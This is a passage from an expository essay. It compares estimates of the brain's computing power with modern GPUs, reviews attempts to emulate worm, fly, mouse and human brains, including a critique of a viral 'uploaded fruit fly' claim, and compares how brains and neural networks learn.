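Some people think 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be more than enough. They start from the same count of spikes but use the lower number of synapses, arguing that 10¹⁵ comes from treating all neurons like the well-connected ones in the cortex. They also allow one FLOP or less per event, because some theories of dendrites require only simple logic, such as checking whether several inputs are active together. They expect that a program written for silicon could do the brain's work with perhaps a hundredth of the arithmetic needed to simulate its neurons, much as a laptop can multiply two numbers faster than it can simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them.

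The factor of 100 is a guess, but applying the mechanistic method to a chip shows that such reductions are possible. Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at roughly 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

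Not knowing how the brain works could also make an estimate too low. The chemical state of a synapse may keep changing between spikes in ways that matter for learning. One counter-estimate therefore assigns 1,000 FLOP per second to every synapse, whether or not a spike arrives, which brings the total back to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The amount of detail in the model affects the estimate more than any of these choices. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that simulates individual molecules.

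### The energy limit on computation

The limit method avoids having to decide which details matter. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits could erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second.

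An ordinary FLOP erases information because it turns two numbers into one. With 8-bit numbers, it erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Existing designs for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

This doesn't strictly limit how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a brain. The brain might rely on physical processes that, like Dreyfus's soap bubble, erase very little information but take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. In principle, a computer can also avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to reverse each step.

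Most of the experts Carlsmith asked nevertheless thought that doing the brain's work would take fewer FLOPs than the number of bits the brain could erase, probably by several orders of magnitude. The brain doesn't seem to operate anywhere near the Landauer limit. A single spike in the cortex releases between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ kT of energy, though it only carries a brief signal along a fibre. Carlsmith finds this evidence about the brain's mechanisms more persuasive than an argument from Landauer's principle alone.

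Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgement. He trained in philosophy, neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him tended to favour low figures.

Better data might not settle the matter quickly. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, and engineers already knew how it worked. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processed information.

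### Ma and Guo's neural spheres

In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (June 2026) put the brain's maximum computing power at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, much higher than Carlsmith's central figure. They model a group of neurons as a "neural sphere", with the cell bodies spread over the surface and the connections running through the inside. In their calculations, this arrangement used the least energy for networks with symmetrical connections.

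Ma and Guo simulated spheres containing 5 to 15,600 neurons. In many cases the activity settled into a repeating pattern that depended on which neurons fired at the start and when. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns. To estimate FLOP/s, they treat either a single spike or the amount of memory a sphere can work on per second as equivalent to some number of FLOPs. The two conversions give maximums of 1.72 × 10¹⁸ and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

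The largest sphere Ma and Guo simulated was less than one five-millionth the size of the brain. Having many patterns also doesn't make a system useful for computation, since even a double pendulum can move in an enormous number of ways. The number of patterns a brain could use depends on how finely it can distinguish them, and random noise can shift the time of a spike by milliseconds. In one comparison with digital memory, Ma and Guo assume a time resolution of 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the Planck time, which is far finer than any neuron could achieve.

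Ma and Guo's simulated neurons also fire far more often than real ones. In a sphere of ten neurons, the average rate was 167 spikes per second, about a thousand times Lennie's estimate of 0.16 for the human cortex. Ma and Guo take their figure for the brain's computing and communication power, about 3 watts, from the same paper by Lennie, but a cortex that fired as fast as their sphere would need far more power than that.

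Their most striking claim is that the brain's energy efficiency reaches 79% of the Landauer limit. They calculate that the computation they attribute to the brain needs at least 2.37 watts, and divide this by the 3 watts. At 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, 2.37 watts is enough to erase 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or 128 bits for each of their FLOPs, the size of two 64-bit numbers. The 79% therefore appears to restate their estimate of computing power in other units, and is not a measurement of neurons' efficiency. If the brain did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same calculation would give an efficiency of about 0.01%.

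Ma and Guo take the closeness to the limit as support for their estimate, but it more naturally suggests that the estimate may be too high. Carlsmith suggests that a neuron might receive up to about 100,000 bits per second. All the brain's neurons together would receive about 10¹⁶ bits per second, nearly 100,000 times fewer than Ma and Guo's estimate requires the brain to erase. They describe their limit as a rough reference and their figures as maximum estimates, and it seems best to treat 6.24 × 10¹⁸ as a speculative upper figure.

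### Current chips and clusters

Nvidia's B200, a GPU that AI companies buy in large numbers, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. Dividing each estimate by this speed gives the number of chips that would supply the arithmetic:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for a lower figure | 10¹⁴ | one twentieth | 50 watts |
| More likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | one half | 500 watts |
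| Top of the mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 50 | 50 kilowatts |
| Neural spheres | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | about 3,100 | 3.1 megawatts |
| Seven-layer network or limit method | about 10²¹ | 500,000 | 500 megawatts |

The true requirements would be higher, because chips rarely reach their full speed and data centres also need power for cooling and networking. Ma and Guo equate their figure to 78,000 of the latest GPUs, but this implies only 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per chip, about the speed of a 2022 gaming card.

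If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or less, the computation is clearly affordable. The 50 kilowatts needed for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost $5 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than most people earn in rich countries. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the computation would still be possible, since companies are building data centres that draw a gigawatt or more, but few employers would pay $50,000 an hour for electricity alone to do the work of one person.

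The feasibility premise would be much harder to defend if intelligence required simulating the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model that tracks the brain's metabolism would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That would take five billion B200s and five terawatts, more than the world's average electricity production. Participants at a 2007 workshop thought a brain emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and this metabolic model. Computing power is therefore a bigger concern for people who want to copy a brain than for people who only want to match its abilities.

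### Memory and moving data

Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data to its processors fast enough, and he warns that one or the other is often the real bottleneck. Izhikevich didn't have enough memory when he simulated a network the size of a brain. Storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program recomputed the connections at every step.

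If a brain-sized network had 10¹⁴ weights and stored each in a single byte, it would need 100 terabytes of memory. A B200 has about 190 gigabytes, so storing the weights would take about 530 chips, even if half a chip could do all the arithmetic.

Memory speed is a separate constraint. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so each of the 530 chips could read through its share of the weights about 42 times per second. If the computer did one multiplication and one addition for each weight it read, it would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 1% of the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that the chips can perform together.

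A program could save time by reading only the weights of synapses that had just received a spike. At 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ spikes per second, the bandwidth of about a dozen chips would be enough in principle. But GPUs read memory efficiently only in large blocks, and the weights the program needs would be scattered. Neuromorphic chips avoid some of this inefficiency by keeping memory and computing together.

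An AGI may need much less memory than one byte per synapse. Language models store a great deal of human knowledge in a few hundred gigabytes, and one estimate based on their size is that an adult's brain holds only 10 to 100 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on a single B200. The brain might spread each piece of information over many synapses because it has to use it in many places at once, whereas a computer can do this with one stored copy. But people might need the extra synapses to learn from few examples, in which case a compressed version would lose that ability. Nobody knows which explanation is right, and the number of chips needed differs by a factor of several hundred between them.

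Moving data takes energy as well as time. In the brain, by one estimate, the spikes travelling along nerve fibres account for 17% of the energy used in grey matter. In a computer, fetching a number from a separate memory chip usually takes much more energy than multiplying it. AI companies reduce the energy needed per request by handling many requests together, so that they share each fetch. If fetching a weight takes 100 times as much energy as using it, a single request takes 101 units of energy per weight, while 100 requests that share the fetch take 2 units each. An AGI working alone would not get this saving, and neither would a thousand AGIs that had each changed their own weights by learning different things on the job.

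### Energy per second, per task and over a lifetime

A data centre serves many people at once, although people often compare its total power with the 20 watts of a single brain. A 100-megawatt data centre serving a million people at once would use 100 watts per person, about as much as a human body at rest.

Power is also a poor guide to the energy needed for a task, because machines and people take different amounts of time. A person who thinks about a problem for an hour uses 20 watt-hours in the brain alone. A 1,000-watt computer that solved it in one minute would use about 17 watt-hours. If the computer also took an hour, it would use 50 times as much energy as the brain.

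Whether a brain or a computer uses less energy depends on the task. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers might take a person five minutes and 6,000 joules of brain energy. A computer needs about one FLOP, which uses roughly 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules on a B200. Brains did not evolve to do long multiplication, though, so a fairer test of neurons would be recognising a predator, where the brain should compare much better. AGI would have to do both kinds of task.

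Training a model can be compared with the first 20 years of a brain's life, in which the brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. If its work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about half as much, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, though later models have used more than a hundred times as much as GPT-3. Performing 6 × 10²³ FLOP on B200s at full speed would take about 88,000 kilowatt-hours, or 25 times the brain's energy.

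A trained network can be copied, though, while every child has to learn from the beginning. ResNet-152, a network for recognising images, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and needs 10¹⁰ to classify one image. Training it therefore took as much computation as classifying a billion images, which is a lot for one user but very little per person when millions use the network. The 3,500 kilowatt-hours also leave out the energy that went into evolution, which prepared the child's brain for learning.

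### Computing power without a program

In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but nobody could make it do everything a person can. Perhaps his range was too low, or perhaps the machine was fast enough and nobody had the right program. Estimates of FLOP/s cannot show which explanation is right, because Carlsmith estimates only how much computing power would be enough for someone who already had the program.

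Training might supply the program, but the amount needed depends on the method. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, played nearly five million games during training. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000. Some forecasters use estimates of the brain's FLOP/s to predict how much training an AGI would need, but they also have to make assumptions about how efficiently it would learn. An untrained network has random weights, so its outputs are useless even if it has as many weights as the brain has synapses and runs on a faster chip.

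## Attempts to simulate whole brains

One way to get a program for general intelligence would be to copy a brain in software. This approach, called brain emulation, is also the most direct test of whether a brain's function can be reproduced in silicon, since it changes the material and tries to keep everything else the same. Nobody has yet made a convincing emulation of any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons, so the evidence comes from partial models.

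*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews these models and distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on one person's diary could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event if the writer did, and not otherwise.

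### What an emulation requires

An emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a working model with a body to control. Recording is the hardest of these to scale up. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time at most. In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but only twice per second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Following all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times per second would produce 14 billion measurements per second, 7,000 times as many as that recording produced. Light also penetrates only 1 to 1.5 millimetres into brain tissue, so this method can't image the deeper parts of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found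 that nobody had recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Among the animals in the review, only worms and fruit flies had finished connectomes in 2025. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covered one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and people had fully checked only about 2% of the neurons in that map. Uncompressed images of an entire human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of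 the world's estimated digital storage in 2025.

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a model also has to calculate what each of them does. One of the simplest models of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value, I is the current arriving from other neurons, and R is the resistance of the membrane. The constant τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets. Researchers can't measure these constants from images of dead tissue, and can at best estimate each synapse's strength indirectly.

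Modellers usually choose values that reproduce recorded activity, but several sets of values may do this equally well. In the equation above, doubling the current from every synapse and halving R leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. An experimenter could tell the two versions apart by injecting a known current, which would raise the voltage half as much in the version with the smaller R. Because recordings of an undisturbed brain are not enough to determine the values, modellers also want data from experiments that activate or silence particular neurons. A full emulation would also need rules for how synapses change with experience, and a real or simulated body, because what an animal senses depends on how it has just moved.

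### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, looks like the obvious animal to simulate first. Researchers published a nearly complete map of its neural connections in 1986, combining parts of five animals. The magazine Asterisk describes the attempts at simulation that followed. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to a poke on the head. Nobody had measured the electrical properties of the real neurons, so the group used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to build a complete model, began in 2011. David Dalrymple, who was working on a parallel project, wrote that year that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

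One of the most complete models of the worm C. elegans is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag. But it covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour, and its developers chose the properties of the synapses to reproduce recorded neural activity.

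The main obstacle to simulating the nervous system of the worm C. elegans is a lack of data on what its neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them, partly because the worm keeps bending and software loses track of which cell is which. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some chemicals travel between neurons without passing through a synapse.

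Researchers can also train a neural network on the recordings alone, without modeling the biology. One group did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. From how quickly the errors shrank as they added data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation and might not respond to something new as a worm would.

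An ordinary computer can run these models because the worm has few neurons, so computing power does not limit them. But having few neurons does not make each one any easier to measure.

### The fruit fly

The finished connectome of the fruit fly brain contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to model nearly the whole brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and made it excitatory or inhibitory according to the chemical the neuron was predicted to release. The only adjustable parameter scaled the strength of all synapses together. They chose its value so that strong activation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

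Shiu and colleagues then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. The predictions were about feeding and cleaning the antennae, such as which neurons respond to a taste and whether silencing or activating a particular neuron changes the behaviour. The 91% therefore measures the model's accuracy on two well-studied circuits, not on everything a fly does.

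The result is still impressive because the model had only one adjustable number, which left the group little room to tune it until it gave the right answers. Most of its success must therefore come from the wiring. But every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, whereas a living brain is always active. As a result, a neuron that inhibits others has no effect in the model unless those others are firing. The model also omits the direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the slow chemical signals, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

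Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found further evidence that wiring matters when they modelled the fly's visual system. They fixed the connections of about 45,000 neurons according to partial connectomes, then trained the remaining values so that the model could detect motion in films. The model's neurons came to respond most strongly to movement in particular directions, as the corresponding neurons do in real flies. Training alone did not explain this match, which depended heavily on the correct wiring and on which synapses were excitatory.

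### Mouse cortex and the human brain

No comparable model of a whole mouse brain exists. In May 2026 the Allen Institute cited a 230,000-neuron column of the visual cortex as an example of what researchers have modelled. About 52,000 of these neurons are detailed models, and the rest are simpler ones around the edge. The modellers estimated most of the connections from statistics and adjusted their strengths until the neurons fired at realistic rates. A later study found that the model still did not correctly reproduce the pattern of electric currents across the cortex. Changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas made the pattern more accurate.

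The Blue Brain Project built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It had no connectome, or map of the connections between real neurons, so it placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the density looked realistic. Critics object that the resulting model is realistic only on average. A circuit's function may depend on exactly which neurons connect, as it does in the fly's visual system.

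The largest simulation, reported in 2024 by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China, had 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used 14,012 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The group simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken nearly ten hours at the slowest speed. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the GPUs spent much of the running time waiting for messages from one another.

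The wiring was based on scans of one researcher's brain. Each point in the scans covers a cube 3 millimetres wide, which contains about two million neurons on average. The scans can show roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, but not which neurons connect. The simulated neurons also had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as real ones. After Lu and colleagues fitted the model to brain scans, its activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the real signals. This shows that the model can match averages over many neurons, which many different arrangements of neurons could produce. The simulation is better evidence about hardware, because it shows that a computer can simulate as many simple neurons as a human brain contains.

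### Data and hardware

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data is a more fundamental limit than hardware. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from the same animal are extremely rare. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva during two hours of tests and is mapping the same fish's connections, but it measured the neurons' activity only about once per second.

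The table gives the rough hardware needed to simulate simple neurons in real time. The values for the worm and fly are the number of neurons multiplied by Schons's figures for one simple neuron, one to ten million operations per second and up to 100 kilobytes of memory.

| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ | up to 30 megabytes | ordinary computer |
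| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | up to 14 gigabytes | gaming computer |
| Mouse | 70 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 2 terabytes | about 20 GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 10¹⁹ | 1 to 3 petabytes | about 20,000 GPUs |

The range for the mouse is wide because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Schons, who led the same project, later gave 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Multiplying Schons's figures for one neuron by the mouse's 70 million neurons gives at most 7 × 10¹⁴, which is closer to the lower estimate. According to both sources, memory and communication between chips limit simulations of large brains more than arithmetic does. A single recent GPU is fast enough for the lower mouse estimate, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least four GPUs.

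AI is reducing the cost of mapping the brain's wiring. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that checks traced neurons, reportedly increased the amount of tissue a person can proofread by a factor of 84. This doesn't help with recording brain activity, which can only be done at the speed of a living brain. Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons also says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Even the three-to-eight-year estimate is a guess, since people once confidently and wrongly expected a worm emulation by 2020.

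### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Dots in the shape of a fly's brain lit up beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote on X that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim. Uploading a fly would mean transferring that individual fly's mind to a computer, which is much more than building a model of a typical fly.

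Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds, and the program then read the activity of a few selected neurons that carry commands out of the brain. It translated this activity into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". The body model's existing controllers carried out the instruction, and the movement changed what the fly sensed next.

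The brain model determined when the simulated fly walked, but not how its six legs moved. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord control the leg movements, and Eon's model included none of them. Many of the flashing dots came from Lappalainen's vision model. Eon acknowledged in a later blog post that this model had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model that can already walk and balance hides the brain model's mistakes, and that even random signals sent to it could produce fly-like behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wanted evidence that the model's neurons fired in the same patterns as a living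 fly's, for example that it had the internal compass flies use to track their heading. Andregg's claim that a specific fly had been uploaded would also require the model to have that fly's memories, and Eon presented no evidence that it did.

Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes him as saying that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be better terms. The article says that Eon joined the parts using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, whereas Eon's blog post describes hand-chosen links. Without a published method, outsiders can't tell how much the connectome contributed. Joining a connectome-based brain model to a body in a closed loop was useful, but the video is not evidence that Eon had emulated a fly.

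### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks later, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd model to show how easily such videos can mislead. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

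The group sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. Reinforcement learning trained this network to copy the joint movements of real walking flies. The training did not change the worm's connectome. The virtual fly learned to walk very realistically, with coordinated legs, although the activity of the worm neurons was meaningless.

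Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without working like one. They say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, since all the learning took place in the neural network that controlled the legs. This is plausible, but they did not test it, although the journal's reviewers asked them to. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the connectome might have supplied a useful rhythm. Another doubted that the approach would work as well for behaviour such as navigating by sight. Even if the reviewers are right about why the model walked, its walking is not evidence that it models a brain faithfully.

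A calculation shows why such evidence is weak. Suppose that before seeing a video, someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a brain model is faithful. Suppose also that a faithful model would produce lifelike walking 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 80% of the time, because training can make up for its faults. Seeing the model walk then raises the chance that it is faithful only to 1.1%:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.011

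If unfaithful models passed some other test only 1% of the time, passing it would raise the chance that a model is faithful to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a good test is one a bad model would probably fail. Predicting what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron is a better test than walking, particularly if the modellers haven't seen the result. Another good test is to scramble the connectome and check whether the model gets worse. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist quoted by The Transmitter, recommends a similar comparison with a randomly connected brain. By this standard, Shiu's 164 predictions are much better evidence than Eon's video.

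The digital sphinx also offers some encouragement for AGI, because the trained network produced the behaviour without a faithful copy of the biology. Most AGI researchers hope to reproduce human abilities in the same way. Other researchers have trained neural networks to make a virtual fly walk and fly without using a connectome. However, walking is a very narrow task, and the training relied on recordings of real flies as examples to imitate.

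### What success or failure would show

If an emulation of an animal kept matching it in new situations, when its neurons were disturbed and as it learned, it would show that a digital computer can do what that animal's brain does at a cost people can pay. That would settle the computability and feasibility premises for that animal. Success with a worm would make it harder to argue that living cells do something no chip can imitate, but it wouldn't show that copying a human brain is affordable, since a human has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. A human brain emulation that ran at a useful speed would be an AGI, so it would also settle the discovery premise.

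The failures so far are much harder to interpret. A simulated worm might not behave like a real one because nobody has measured the real worm's synapses, or because the model leaves out chemistry that would take too much computing power to simulate. Until researchers have those measurements, they can't tell whether a simulation failed because of missing data or a hardware limit.

The worm is a good animal for separating the two explanations because it has only 302 neurons. A single B200 chip could devote about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s to each one, more than 300 times what the seven-layer network needed to imitate one large cortical neuron. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, by disturbing the neurons systematically over thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from such data worked, the problem would have been missing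 data. If it failed, and improved only as modellers added more chemistry, the increasing amount of extra computation needed for each improvement would be the first direct measurement of how much the worm's brain depends on being alive.

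## Experiments comparing how brains and neural networks compute and learn

Even without an emulation, researchers can compare how brains and neural networks perform the same task. Four differences come up most often: how each determines which connections to change, how much experience it needs, whether it can keep learning without losing old skills, and how it handles time. A difference can come from the chip, the algorithm, or the network's training. Only one that comes from the chip would count against digital hardware. If the cause is the algorithm or the training, people might still fail to find a better one, but then the discovery premise would be wrong.

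### Deciding which connections to change

After a mistake, a brain or a network has to change some of its connections, although most of them had little to do with the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by working backwards from the output. Take a chain of two connections, in which an input x passes through a weight w₁ to a middle unit h, and then through a weight w₂ to the output y:

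h = w₁x, y = w₂h, L = ½(y − t)²

Here t is the correct answer and L is the loss. The effect of each weight on the loss is:

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t)·h

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t)·w₂·x

If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and t = 0, the output is 1 and the formulas give 2 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂, so the correction to w₁ is four times as large. But the formula for w₁ contains w₂, the strength of a different connection further along the chain. A program can look this number up in memory, whereas a synapse has no obvious way to receive information about the strength of a synapse on another cell, and spikes normally travel along a nerve fibre in only one direction.

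To learn by backpropagation, the brain would need a second set of connections to carry errors backwards, each exactly as strong as the corresponding forward connection. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) calls this the weight transport problem and notes that no known biological mechanism could keep the two sets matched. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that backpropagation needs coordination across the whole network. Backpropagation also alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass, whereas animals don't stop perceiving to learn.

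Neurons probably don't run exact backpropagation, then, but an approximation might be enough. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can still learn when its backward connections have fixed, random strengths. If a random 0.7 replaced w₂ in the formula above, the correction to w₁ would be 0.7 instead of 2, which is too small but in the right direction. A random number can have the wrong sign, but training tends to align the forward weights with the random ones. Another approximation, e-prop, is among the most successful brain-like learning rules for tasks that unfold over time. According to *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026), e-prop performs worse when feedback connections are sparse, as they are in brains.

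A cruder solution is to broadcast one signal to all the neurons, as the brain does when it releases dopamine after a reward. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls this inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) suggests that brains may combine such broadcasts with feedback connections.

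Harnett's group at MIT looked for signals addressed to individual neurons. Researchers normally don't know how a particular neuron contributes to an animal's behaviour, so they can't tell what its error signal should be. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing each neuron's contribution themselves. They linked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a screen, so that the difference in activity between the groups rotated a striped pattern. When the pattern reached a target angle, the mouse got a sugary reward. Six mice learned the task. The group recorded each neuron both near its cell body and far out on its dendrites, where many theorists expect feedback to arrive.

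While the error was shrinking, the dendrites in one group were more active than their cell bodies would predict, and those in the other group were less active. The pattern reversed while the error was growing. This happened in all six mice, and a single broadcast signal could not explain it, because such a signal would have pushed both groups the same way. A simple classifier could use the dendritic signals to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time. It could also predict a trial's outcome in advance 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, these signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

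This is the best evidence so far that brains send neurons individual teaching signals, as backpropagation does. Unlike the signals in classical backpropagation, though, these followed changes in the error rather than its size. Francioni and colleagues also can't yet say how much the signals teach the neurons and how much they help the mouse do the task in the moment, because inhibiting the dendrites throughout the task could disrupt either. These neurons also controlled the screen directly, while the hard part of credit assignment concerns neurons many steps away from the outcome.

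*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the brain might handle those distant neurons. In its simulated cortex, some cells represent the world and others signal errors, and both work continuously rather than in alternating passes. The model approximates backpropagation across many brain areas, whereas models that compute errors inside dendrites failed in the team's simulations when there were more than two areas. The model is still a hypothesis about real cortex, but it makes the old objections look less decisive.

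Nobody has made a brain-like learning rule work as well as backpropagation in very large networks. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed the alternatives and found that the largest trained networks all still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to hardware. GPUs are much better at multiplying large tables of numbers, which backpropagation requires, than at making scattered local updates.

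The chip influences which algorithm people choose, but it doesn't prevent a computer from running the others. If anything, this is easier on a computer, because it can read w₂ directly. The difference would matter for AGI only if the brain's learning rule had an advantage over backpropagation, most plausibly that it needs less data and forgets less.

### Learning from less data

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that children hear 10⁷ to 10⁸ words during early development, while large language models often train on 10¹² to 10¹³. The models therefore get 10,000 to a million times as many. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts a child's total at about 50 million words by age five, when children process grammar much as adults do. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives about 100 million by age 12.

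The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, invites researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In their report on the first round, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) wrote that language models typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child and still did worse than people on many tests.

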